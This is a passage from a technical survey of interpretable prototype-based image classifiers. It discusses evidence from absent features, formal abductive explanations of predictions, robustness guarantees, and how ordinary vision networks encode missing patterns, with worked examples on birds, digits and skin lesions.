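The collapse appeared only when Saralajew and colleagues combined a fixed budget with a ban on evidence from absence. Neither is enough on its own. PIP-Net also reasons only positively, with the same backbone, and scores 84.3 per cent. The full revised model has a fixed budget and does not collapse.

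A thought experiment in the paper's appendix helps explain why combining positive and negative reasoning is difficult. Two similar classes share N features, and class A has one that class B lacks. With positive reasoning alone, N + 1 features support A and only N support B. If the absence of the extra feature also counts as evidence for B, N + 1 features support each class.

The imbalance becomes a serious obstacle when the weights have to sum to one. Suppose N is 4 and the model detects every feature perfectly. A photograph of class A then contains everything that B requires, so B scores 1. A can't score more than 1 either, so it can at best tie. If B instead puts a fifth of its weight on the absence of A's extra feature, B scores only 0.8 on this photograph and A wins.

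PIP-Net can avoid the tie without treating a feature's absence as evidence. It could give A a weight of 0.9 for each shared feature and 1 for the extra one, and B a weight of 1 for each shared feature. A would then score 4.6 to B's 4 on photographs of A, and 3.6 to B's 4 on photographs of B.

Evidence from absence thus restores a freedom that the fixed budget takes away. The same is true of the two red birds. Adding 0.3 to both species' weights for the pointed beak, and 0.4 to both weights for the broad beak, removes all the negative weights:

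Flycatcher: 0.4 + 0.7 · d(pointed beak) + 0.2 · d(red plumage)

Cardinal: 0.3 + 0.9 · d(broad beak) + 0.2 · d(red plumage)

As with NP-ProtoPNet's weights, this changes neither the decisions nor the leads, and the margin loss depends only on the leads. A head with positive weights and one constant per class could therefore make the same decisions as the revised head if its weights didn't have to fit the budget.

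Purely positive reasoning with a fixed budget can still work. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scores the shape and texture of each part on a greyscale image, scores its colour separately and multiplies the two. A class's score is the average over its own parts. With 12 parts per class, each has a weight of 1/12, and a missing part adds nothing to the score. The model also uses a ConvNeXt backbone for shape and texture, and it reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on CUB and 91.6 per cent on Stanford Cars.

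LucidPPN avoids the tie between A and B because its classes share no parts. It has 2,400 parts for the 200 bird species, and training pushes the scores of a species' parts towards one on photographs of that species and towards zero on all others. Two species with the same kind of beak can therefore have beak parts that respond differently. The positive-only version of the revised classifier has only 768 components for all species together.

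The ResNet-50 version of the revised classifier is further evidence that the classifier does not need to reason from absences. Saralajew and colleagues observe that this version, which has 2,000 components, rarely uses negative reasoning, yet it scores 83.3 per cent on CUB. They think the lack of negative reasoning makes its predictions less reliable. Its accuracy is 4.5 points below that of the ConvNeXt version, but the backbone may explain most of this gap, since the plain networks listed by Janusz and colleagues differ by 3.9 points.

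### The effect of the loss function

The loss function may also have contributed to the collapse. Saralajew and colleagues describe the positive-only model as a PIP-Net with a different constraint on its weights. If they also kept PIP-Net's loss, the probability of a class with score x was proportional to x² + 1. Under a fixed budget no score can exceed 1, so even if the correct species scored 1 and the other 199 scored 0, its probability would be 2/201, or about 1 per cent. Perfect classification would lower the cross-entropy only from 5.30 to 4.61. With the 37 classes in Oxford Pets, the highest possible probability is about 5 per cent, and the positive-only model did best on that data set.

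The MNIST experiments allow a fairer test. Saralajew and colleagues report that negative reasoning raises accuracy by 10 points, from 77.3 to 87.4 per cent, but they trained the positive-only model with cross-entropy and the full model with the margin loss. They also trained both kinds of model with a third loss, designed for robustness to altered images. The table compares the accuracies, in per cent, of models that use squared distances and share one setting across all components for how quickly detection falls with distance.

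| Distance | Training loss | With absence | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Margin / cross-entropy | 86.6 | 74.1 |
| Euclidean | Robustness loss for both | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Tangent | Margin / cross-entropy | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| Tangent | Robustness loss for both | 95.7 | 96.0 |

When both models use the same loss, most of the advantage disappears. The appendix contains ten such pairs with different distances and settings. The model with absence is ahead in five, by up to 2.0 points, and behind in five, by up to 0.7, for an average lead of 0.2 points. With the Euclidean distance, changing the loss raised the positive-only model's score by 17.6 points, more than adding absence did in any of the comparisons.

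These are small models for handwritten digits, so the result may not hold for birds. A direct test would train both versions on CUB with the margin loss, keeping everything else unchanged.

The fixed budget also reduces accuracy on MNIST. An ordinary radial-basis-function network, whose weights can take any value, scored 92.2 per cent with squared Euclidean distances, compared with 87.4 for the revised classifier. Saralajew and colleagues accept the lower accuracy in exchange for interpretable weights.

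### Beaks, water and two ways to write a seven

The invented example of the two red birds is based on an explanation that Saralajew and colleagues show for a photograph of a vermilion flycatcher. PIP-Net matches regions with similar colours, while the revised classifier counts a pointed beak as present and the cardinal's broad beak as absent. The pointed-beak component also responds to such beaks on other species. If both beak labels are right, the explanation shows how the two species differ, which a list of red patches does not.

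On the fish crow photograph, the revised classifier also uses a component for smooth throat feathers in opposite ways, counting its presence in favour of the crow and its absence in favour of the raven. However, the largest single contribution for either species comes from a component that supports the raven, and the researchers can't interpret it. The classifier still chooses the crow because several other components together outweigh that one.

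The classifier sometimes uses the absence of a background feature as evidence. For a photograph of a cardinal, it counts the absence of water, because cardinals in CUB usually appear away from the coast. The same evidence would be present in a photograph of any inland bird, or in an indoor photograph with no bird at all.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the priors of the black-footed albatross with those of other birds to check whether related species share components. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It was 1.1 for the Laysan albatross, 4.4 for the least auklet and 5.1 for the crested auklet. The standard measure can't exceed 1, so these values must be on another scale, but their order fits how closely the birds are related.

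The clearest explanations come from a model without a backbone. It uses components of 7 by 7 pixels on MNIST and has two plans for each digit. For the digit 7, it learned one plan for the American form and one for the European form with a crossbar. The American plan requires the upper right corner and forbids two round shapes, which helps rule out a 9. The European plan requires the crossing in the middle, among other details, and forbids curves. These components are much closer than the whole-digit components of 2019 to the original idea of a digit with required and forbidden strokes, and a person can compare them directly with the pixels.

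Saralajew and colleagues call it misleading to describe any deep prototype network as interpretable, and say that a good classification head makes such a network partially interpretable at best. The head shows how much each component contributes, but the backbone doesn't show why a patch resembles a component. The researchers can't explain why one component matters more than another, and when a patch contains both bird and background, they often can't tell which one the model used. They also warn that the names given to components may depend largely on what the viewer expects to see. In the notes published with the trained models, they add that the highlighted location can be wrong if someone deliberately alters the image.

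### How far an image can change

The fixed formula makes it possible to prove that small changes to an image can't alter the answer. In the theorem, each detection value is exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly detection falls with distance. A change of size ε can move the image towards or away from a component by at most ε, so it can multiply or divide each detection value by at most exp(ε/σ). Saralajew and colleagues assume the worst case for every component and calculate the size at which the lead could reach zero:

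ε = σ · ln( (B + √(B² + 4 · |A| · C)) / (2 · |A|) )

C represents the detections that help the correct class against a rival, |A| represents those that hurt it, and B is the difference between the two classes' constants. If the values of σ differ, the smallest one applies. The limit is the smallest result across all rivals.

For the flycatcher with a visible beak, C is 0.79, |A| is 0.25 and B is 0.1, so no change smaller than 0.69σ can switch the classification to cardinal. With the beak hidden, C falls to 0.23 and the guaranteed limit falls to 0.17σ. The bound is conservative because it treats each class separately, which allows the detection of red plumage to fall for the flycatcher and rise for the cardinal at the same time, although this is impossible. Leaving out the plumage, which can't affect the flycatcher's lead over the cardinal, raises the limit with the beak visible to 1.18σ.

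On MNIST, the guarantees also covered far fewer images than the model classified correctly under attack. Saralajew and colleagues considered changes of size 1, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. Using squared distances and the robustness loss, they could guarantee a correct answer for 15.2 per cent of test images, although the model withstood their attacks on 62.8 per cent. Without the robustness loss, the guarantee covered only 0.2 per cent, but the model withstood attacks on 68.1 per cent.

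When a model has a backbone, the guarantee applies to changes in the latent vectors, and a tiny change in the pixels can cause a large change in those vectors. The bird classifier also calculates its detection values with a softmax instead of the exponential formula in the theorem. Saralajew and colleagues could not reliably train models that used exponential detection on top of a deep backbone.

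## 2025–2026: Proving which prototype scores fix a prediction

Saralajew and colleagues used a proof to find how far detection values can change before the classifier might name another species. A proof can also show how many scores an explanation must list for those scores alone to guarantee the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) calculated this number for ProtoPNet in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. It averaged 239 on CUB, while the usual explanation shows ten matches or fewer. Each species has ten prototypes, so on average at least 229 of the listed scores belong to other species and are needed to rule out a better match for another species.

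### Facts that guarantee an answer

An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the rest of the input is. Suppose a model receives two whole numbers and outputs 1 if at least one is positive. For the inputs 3 and 2, the fact that the first number is 3 guarantees the output, and so does the fact that the second is 2. Each of these explanations is minimal, because removing anything from it would lose the guarantee.

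The example comes from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), which applied the idea to neural networks. For an image, the facts are the pixel values. The algorithm starts with all the pixels and checks them one by one. It drops a pixel if a solver proves that the remaining pixels still guarantee the prediction, and otherwise keeps it. For small networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, it kept 64 per cent of the 784 pixels on average and took about 53 seconds per image. The pixels it kept for a 1 did not follow the shape of the digit. Some ways of writing a 3 cover the whole area of a 1, so guaranteeing the prediction also requires pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3.

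In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) let the pixels outside an explanation change only slightly, which shortens the explanation. On handwritten digits, explanations for one of their networks averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. An explanation for a 2 concentrated on the centre of the image, where turning black pixels white could produce an 8.

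### Why the best matches may not be enough

An Abductive Latent Explanation uses prototype scores, or distances between prototypes and latent patches, instead of pixels. Soria and colleagues introduce it with an invented model that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin. In one image, the royal penguin's beak scores 8 and no other prototype scores more than 3, so the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47. In a second image, the royal penguin's beak is still the best match, with a score of 8, but the emperor penguin's beak scores 6 and its yellow neck patch scores 7, so the emperor penguin wins by 137 points to 115. An explanation that showed only the best match would be the same for both images, even though the model predicts different classes.

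A smaller example shows how the list grows until it guarantees the prediction. Suppose a model classifies only two species, the clay-coloured sparrow and the Brewer's sparrow. Each species has a head prototype and a wing prototype, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. In one photograph, the clay-coloured head scores 4.0, the Brewer's head 2.5, the clay-coloured wing 1.5 and the Brewer's wing 1.0. The model predicts the clay-coloured sparrow, which totals 5.5 against 3.5 for the Brewer's sparrow.

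The algorithm adds scores to the list from highest to lowest, so an unlisted score can't exceed the lowest listed one. In ProtoPNet, it also can't fall below zero. After each addition, the algorithm sets the unlisted scores to the values within these limits that are worst for the predicted species.

| Scores in the list | Highest possible unlisted score | Lowest possible total, clay-coloured | Highest possible total, Brewer's | Guaranteed? |
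|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head (4.0) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | No |
| The same and Brewer's head (2.5) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | No |
| The same and clay-coloured wing (1.5) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Yes |

The finished explanation has two matches in favour of the clay-coloured sparrow, but these don't guarantee the prediction by themselves. It also needs to include that the Brewer's head scored only 2.5 and the Brewer's wing at most 1.5. The model doesn't penalise a species because a part is present, or treat a part's absence as evidence. But it chooses the species with the highest total, so a proof of its choice must show that the rival's parts did not match too well.

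With more classes, the algorithm repeats the check for each rival. For a predicted class A and a rival B, it calculates the smallest possible lead,

Σ_j (w_Aj − w_Bj) · s_j

using the lowest possible score where the weight difference is positive and the highest possible score where it is negative. Adding a constant to all of a prototype's weights leaves the explanation unchanged, just as it leaves the prediction unchanged.

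The woodpecker sheet from 2019 fails this check. Its three displayed matches contribute 16.9 points, and the lowest has a similarity score of 3.890. Even if these are the three highest scores in the model, a rival species could have ten unlisted prototypes that each score just under 3.890. With weights near 1, those prototypes would give the rival almost 39 points.

### Limits from distances

A reader of such a list has to accept that no unlisted prototype scored higher. Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, the first version of the work, acknowledge that the list doesn't prove this. The later paper adds two methods that derive the limits from geometry. Each fact in the explanation is then the distance between one latent patch z and one prototype p. The distance between p and any other prototype q is part of the trained model, so the triangle inequality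 limits the distance from z to q:

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

A close match with one prototype can prove that the same patch matches another one poorly. Suppose a patch lies 0.2 from the clay-coloured head, which lies 1.0 from the Brewer's head. The patch must be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the Brewer's head, which ProtoPNet's similarity formula converts into a score between 0.53 and 0.94.

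However, the proof covers only that patch. Ruling out a high score for the Brewer's head requires a limit for all 49 patches, because a patch without any listed distance could lie exactly on the rival's prototype.

The second method combines several distances. A patch with known distances to two prototypes must lie where two spheres around those prototypes intersect, and a smaller ball encloses that intersection. For two prototypes 1.0 apart, with the patch 0.6 from one and 0.8 from the other, the ball has a radius of 0.48. Each further distance can shrink the ball, which tightens the limits on the patch's distances to all the other prototypes.

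Both methods build an explanation by adding the closest patch-prototype pair not yet included, recalculating the limits, and repeating until no rival class can win. They then try removing each pair and put it back if the guarantee fails without it. The result is minimal, though removing pairs in a different order could leave a different set. Unlike the pixel methods, they need no external solver.

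### The length of a guarantee

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven data sets. The table gives the average length of the triangle method's explanations for six of these data sets, separately for correct and wrong predictions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Data set | Accuracy | Scores, correct | Scores, wrong | Pairs, correct | Pairs, wrong |
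|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Oxford Pets | 82% | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 90% | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB | 84% | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

The average was below ten scores only on the seventh data set, the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it was 8.8. The first version of the work used a less accurate CUB model, and the ten best matches never guaranteed that model's prediction. It needed 427 scores on average, and each explanation took 0.6 seconds.

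One reason for the long lists may be ProtoPNet's many small weights. A reader could ignore any one of them, but a proof has to include them all. In a CUB model, 1,980 prototypes belong to neither the predicted species nor a given rival. Suppose half of them have a weight that is 0.01 higher for the rival than for the predicted species, and each of their unlisted scores could be as high as 2. In the worst case, together they give the rival a gain of about 20 points, more than the red-bellied woodpecker's lead of 15.85 over the red-cockaded.

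Distances work best on the two CIFAR sets, where the model has a single latent patch for the whole image. On a 7 by 7 grid, the explanations need hundreds of patch-prototype pairs even for correct predictions. For wrong predictions on CUB and Oxford Pets, the average number of pairs equals the maximum possible, so every explanation repeated the model's entire comparison of patches with prototypes. The method that uses balls did not finish within two days on any of the four data sets with larger photographs.

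Wrong predictions probably need longer explanations because their leads are smaller, which requires tighter limits on the rivals. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could be a sign of uncertainty, but they don't test how well length identifies errors. Wu and colleagues ran such a test on their pixel explanations. A simple classifier using an explanation's size and the network's confidence could tell correct predictions from wrong ones in 82 per cent of cases for handwritten digits and 73 per cent for traffic signs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Because the classifier used both measures, these figures don't show how much size helps beyond confidence alone.

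Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading. In the first version of their paper, they also state that other samples match those explanations but receive a different prediction, which their check doesn't prove. The check varies each unlisted score independently to find a combination that would change the prediction, but there may be no photograph that produces that combination. For example, two prototypes with almost identical vectors can't score 4 and 0 on the same image. A shorter list might therefore be enough for every possible photograph, even though the check can't confirm it. The penguin example does show that the best matches need not determine the prediction, but the lists are long partly because the check is conservative.

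### Other similarity functions

The geometric methods of 2025 require straight-line distances, which many newer models don't use. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended these methods to four other designs.

TesNet and similar models compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The angles obey the triangle inequality, although their cosines don't. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 70 degrees from a second, the patch must be between 50 and 90 degrees from the second, so the cosine of that angle lies between 0 and 0.64. This requires scaling every patch vector to length one. For models that give each prototype a width as well as a position, the extension first converts scores back into straight-line distances. For ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity from its maximum, the extension calculates limits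 for both values and combines them in the least favourable way.

The argument is simpler for PIP-Net because the values of all its prototypes at one patch sum to 1. If the values of the listed prototypes add up to 0.9 at a patch, no other prototype can exceed 0.1 there.

A second method for PIP-Net uses the model's sparse, non-negative weights. The explanation starts with every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. For rival classes, the algorithm assumes that every unlisted prototype has the maximum presence score of 1. It then finds the rival that could score highest and adds the prototype that lowers this possible score the most. Suppose the predicted class scores 6 and a rival has one prototype with a weight of 8. The rival could score 8, so the prediction is not yet certain. If the prototype's actual presence score is 0.05, listing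 it reduces the rival's highest possible score to 0.4. The algorithm therefore tends to add prototypes that have large weights for a rival class and are nearly absent from the image.

On Oxford Pets, these explanations contained 30 prototypes on average. Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net found only about four prototypes in each pet photograph, two of them relevant to the predicted breed. If the newer model is similar, a complete justification of its prediction consists mostly of statements that a prototype is absent or nearly absent, even though PIP-Net never adds points for an absence.

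The next table gives the average number of scores when the algorithm lists the highest ones. "Gaussian" refers to a ProtoPNet whose prototypes have widths.

| Model | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |

PIP-Net needs 18 scores on CUB, far fewer than ProtoPNet's 314, and Soria and colleagues attribute its short explanations to its sparse, non-negative head. The advantage isn't consistent, though. On Oxford Pets, TesNet needs fewer scores than PIP-Net with either method. On CUB, PIP-Net's sparse-weight method includes 28 per cent of the prototypes, or about 215, far more than listing the highest scores does. The results also vary between models of the same design. ProtoPNet needed 239 scores on CUB in 2025 and 314 in 2026, with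 the same 84 per cent accuracy.

Listing the highest scores took about two seconds or less on average in every case. The geometric methods took much longer. For ProtoPNet on CUB, an explanation took three and a half minutes with the triangle inequality and 41 minutes with balls. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, neither method finished on CUB within the time limit.

Soria and colleagues prefer to compare models by relative size, which is an explanation's length divided by the largest possible length. By this measure, PIP-Net's explanations from sums at each patch are the shortest, at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. But on Oxford Pets they still contain 190 pairs, so their small relative size doesn't make them easier to read.

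### From scores to photographs

These proofs start from the latent patches and assume that the backbone has encoded the photograph properly. They also fix each listed score at its exact value. If noise or compression changes a listed score from 4.0 to 3.9, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the prediction stays the same. The explanation therefore doesn't show that the prediction is stable under small changes to the photograph.

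Proofs that cover the whole network are still limited to much simpler cases. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents the first approximate abductive explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantees hold only if the pixels outside an explanation stay within a set range. The method uses conservative estimates of the network's output, so an explanation may contain more pixels than necessary.

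The proofs don't show what a prototype means either. Soria and colleagues chose names such as "royal beak" to make their example easy to follow, and they note that training neither uses nor produces such names. A proof can show that prototype 4 scored 8 and that the other prototypes scored too low to change the result. It would still be valid if people saw no resemblance between the prototype and the matching patch, as often happened in the user studies.

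In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", to explain the predictions of ordinary image networks. They derive a vector for each concept from written captions using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They erase concepts from an image's representation and check whether the prediction changes. They look for both abductive explanations and contrastive ones, which are minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. For some photographs of ships, such a set consists of "bay", which the representation resembles, and "countryside", which it points away from.

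Canizales and colleagues avoid testing every combination of concepts by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns a prediction away from the original class. They report evidence supporting this assumption for their models. But it can fail if a model penalizes a class for a concept's presence, because restoring that concept may make a rival class win.

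## 2026: Absent features inside ordinary image networks

Ordinary image networks also respond to missing features, although they aren't designed to. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained on ImageNet and found that most of their units (single neurons or channels) became less active when particular patterns appeared. None of these networks was a prototype model, but prototype classifiers use such networks as backbones, so a classifier whose head counts only matches may still depend on what an image lacks.

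### Units that encode an absence

Hesse and colleagues compare an image with and without a concept. A concept can be any family of patterns that affect a unit in the same way, such as dog snouts. Unit j encodes the absence of the concept in that image if

f_j(image with the concept) < f_j(image without it)

This definition covers both meanings of negative reasoning. If a unit's activation falls when a snout appears, the drop is a penalty for presence. The activation is higher when the snout is missing, so later layers can also use it as evidence from absence.

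Whether a class output encodes an absence can depend on whether one looks at its logit or its probability. In NP-ProtoPNet, the logit for "normal" falls when a Covid prototype matches, so it encodes the absence of that match. With the equivalent weights of 2 and 0, the logit doesn't change, so it encodes no absence, but the probability of "normal" falls by the same amount as before.

A network needs two things to build such a unit: a negative connection and a source of positive activation.

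z = max(0, a · u − b · v)

Here v is the activation of a unit that detects the concept, u is the positive source, and a and b are positive weights. Suppose a · u is 1, and b · v is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't. Then z is 0 with the concept and 1 without it. Without the positive source, z would be 0 in both cases. The source can be a constant, an average over the previous layer, or another concept. If it is another concept, z is positive when that concept is present and the first is absent.

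A unit like z turns a missing feature into a positive number, which the next layer can count in favour of a class. This is evidence against Saralajew and colleagues' 2019 argument that networks using ReLU reason only positively. Negative connections are also common, making up half of the learned weights in a typical deep network according to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes a unit that detects black-and-white images mostly through negative weights on colour features.

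Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to learn such a unit. Its task was to detect whether an image of 32 by 32 pixels contained a green pixel. Every image also had between 8 and 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue, and their number was unrelated to the answer. One first-layer channel learned to respond to green and the other to red and blue. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on the red-blue channel and a negative weight on the green one.

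That output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and −0.11 after the researchers added one, so the green pixel subtracts 0.33. About ten red and blue pixels supply the 0.22, which means one green pixel cancels out about 15 of them. The network has no constant term, so an image with 20 red and blue pixels and one green pixel would probably still get a positive score for "no green pixel". The unit detects the absence reliably only if the number of red and blue pixels stays within the range seen in training.

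### Explanations from what is missing

*Feature Visualization* (2017) names two main ways of studying a network. Feature visualization generates examples of what a unit responds to, usually by searching for an input that maximises the unit's activation. Attribution estimates how much each part of a given image contributed to an output.

Attribution and activation maximisation can both miss an encoded absence. In an image without a green pixel, attribution can highlight only the red and blue pixels. An image that maximises the "no green pixel" output also leaves green out, but doesn't reveal that green is the colour that matters. A prototype explanation has the same limitation when it shows only patches that matched.

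Earlier researchers asked what one could add to an image to change its class. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that is enough for the classification, and a pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that must stay absent. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5.

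To find a pertinent negative for an image x, the method looks for an addition δ that minimises

c · f(x, δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term shrinks as the original class's score falls below the best rival's, up to a chosen margin, so minimizing it favors a change of class. The next two terms keep the addition small, and the last keeps the result realistic. AE is an autoencoder trained to reproduce ordinary digits, so it reproduces unnatural images poorly. The constants c, β and γ set the balance between the terms. The search may only add signal to the image.

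Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negative changed the class every time, which is expected because the search selects additions that do so. A test on company invoices is more informative. Experts judged explanations of the network's risk ratings for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives and 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives. They evidently had no trouble with absences, but the features had names, such as whether a supplier was on a list of risky vendors, so nobody had to judge whether a picture contained them.

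In a black-and-white image of a digit, a black pixel means that nothing is there. A colour photograph has no pixel value with that meaning, and brightening its pixels can make it unrealistic without adding anything a person could name. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore measured the presence of concepts such as glasses or a smile, and defined an addition as a change that raises some of these measures without lowering any. They applied this method to images of faces, skin lesions and clothes.

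*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, a changed input that receives a different prediction. Hesse and colleagues object that many counterfactual methods swap parts between images, which both removes and adds something. On the toy images, one such method correctly picked out the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on its presence for one class, its absence for the other, or both.

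Their own remedies adapt the two standard methods. Non-target attribution calculates the attribution for a class on images of other classes. For the "no green pixel" output, it uses images that do contain a green pixel, and the pixel then receives a negative attribution. The other remedy searches for an input that minimises a unit's activation:

x* = argmin_x z_j(x)

Here z_j is the value before ReLU, because ReLU would set every suppressed value to zero. In the toy network, the least activating patch contains a green pixel.

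Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation is new. Researchers had already minimised activations in 2017, and some adversarial attacks calculate gradients for a class other than the correct one. The new part is using the results to identify features whose absence matters. The method also found that the output for "green pixel" falls when red pixels appear, even though the absence of red pixels doesn't help to separate the classes.

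### Patches that suppress a unit

To look for encoded absences in real networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 ImageNet photographs that most activated each unit in the last backbone layer. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. The patches were either random or taken from the image regions that activated the unit most or least. The table shows averages over all units.

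| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, random patches lowered the average by 10 per cent and the least activating patches lowered it by 68 per cent. If the photographs had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each patch covered less than 5 per cent of the area. Random patches covered just as much of the photograph, so the loss of useful parts can't explain the 68 per cent fall.

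But some of the effect may not reach the classifier. With larger patches, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, so the measurements include negative values that ReLU would later replace with zero. The evidence from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is weaker. The model divides an image into small pieces, and Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest value among them. A patch chosen for its low activation is likely to lower this minimum at its own position, even if it suppresses nothing elsewhere.

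Compared with random patches, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Suppression is therefore widespread, though not necessarily strong in every unit. In ResNet-50, suppression was strongest in the first and last of the four blocks tested. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle blocks mainly build features from what is present.

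The researchers also tried patches chosen by an earlier method that describes units with logical expressions, some of which contain "not". These patches lowered activations barely more than random patches did. In these expressions, "not" means that a unit's active regions don't overlap with a concept in the images examined, which can happen without the concept suppressing the unit.

In ResNet-50, some units that respond to parts of one dog breed are suppressed by parts of a similar breed. One unit that matters for recognising Border collies is less active when patches from Leonbergers appear. In the paper's opening illustration, the absence of other breeds' snouts adds to the evidence for an Irish setter. Hesse and colleagues think that such absences help most in distinguishing similar classes, and could help the network recognise a Border collie whose snout is partly hidden. That works only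 if a Leonberger's features would have been visible had the dog been one.

These examples may make the units look tidier than they are. The researchers hand-picked three of eight candidate patches for each picture. For two of the units, they also show the full sets, which contain several unrelated concepts.

A further test measured the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, Hesse and colleagues found the most important unit in the second-to-last layer and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84 per cent of photographs, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing another dog also adds evidence for that dog. When the researchers prevented every unit from rising above its original activation, the rates fell to 8.2 per cent for the selected patches and 3.5 per cent for random ones. Most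 of the changes therefore depended on what the patches added, and suppression alone accounts for a difference of about five percentage points. The test probably understates the combined effect of all the absences, because it selected patches for only one unit per photograph.

### Correcting half of a shortcut

A network can learn a shortcut from a feature's absence as well as its presence. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of skin lesions, half benign and half malignant. They pasted a colourful patch into every benign training photograph and none of the malignant ones.

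An existing correction, which they call presence debiasing, adds a penalty during training if pixels in the coloured patch affect the benign score. Their extended version also penalises the patch's effect on the malignant score:

loss = BCE + λ · (|A_benign| + |A_malignant|)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the classification loss. The other two terms are the average sizes of the attributions inside the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is a non-target attribution because it concerns the malignant score on a benign photograph. For a fair comparison, the version that corrects only presence doubles the weight of its single term.

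The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two classes and five training runs. When the shortcut is reversed, the patches are on the malignant photographs instead of the benign ones.

| Correction | Patches as in training | Shortcut reversed | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 51 |
| Presence | 92 | 41 | 77 |
| Presence and absence | 89 | 59 | 81 |

The uncorrected network classified nearly every photograph without a patch as malignant, including 96 per cent of the benign ones. Correcting presence helped, but the network still recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88 per cent of those without one.

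The reason is the same equivalence that makes the signs of NP-ProtoPNet's weights uninformative. If a patch adds 3 points to the benign logit, the usual correction removes this effect, but the network can produce the same difference between the logits by having the patch subtract 3 points from the malignant logit. Penalizing the patch's effect on that difference should prevent both, though Hesse and colleagues don't test this.

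On photographs without patches, the fully corrected network reached 81 per cent, the same as a network trained without the shortcut. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias. Part of it seems to remain, because on the reversed data the corrected network recognised only 43 per cent of malignant lesions with a patch. Some of this loss might affect any network that had never seen a malignant lesion with a patch. They don't report how the network trained without the shortcut performs on the reversed data, which would have shown whether it does. They also chose λ for the best accuracy on unbiased data, the same measure on which the two networks tie.

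In two further experiments, correcting absence raised accuracy on reversed data from 46 to 64 per cent when only half of the training images followed the shortcut, but just from 56 to 60 per cent for a vision transformer.

The correction also requires someone to know about the shortcut and mark its location in the training images. Here it roughly doubled the amount of computation, which grows with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues also describe a more basic limit. Nobody can add a concept to a photograph or remove it without changing something else, so every such test only approximates their definition.

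### Absences behind a positive match

Hesse and colleagues did not test prototype classifiers, and mention NP-ProtoPNet only as a specialised design that uses absences. Any implication for prototype models is therefore an inference. A head that counts only present prototypes may sit on a backbone whose features already encode absences. A latent patch could then match a prototype partly because something is missing from the photograph, and the head would add positive points for the match. A reader would see one wing beside another and could not tell that a missing stripe had raised the score.

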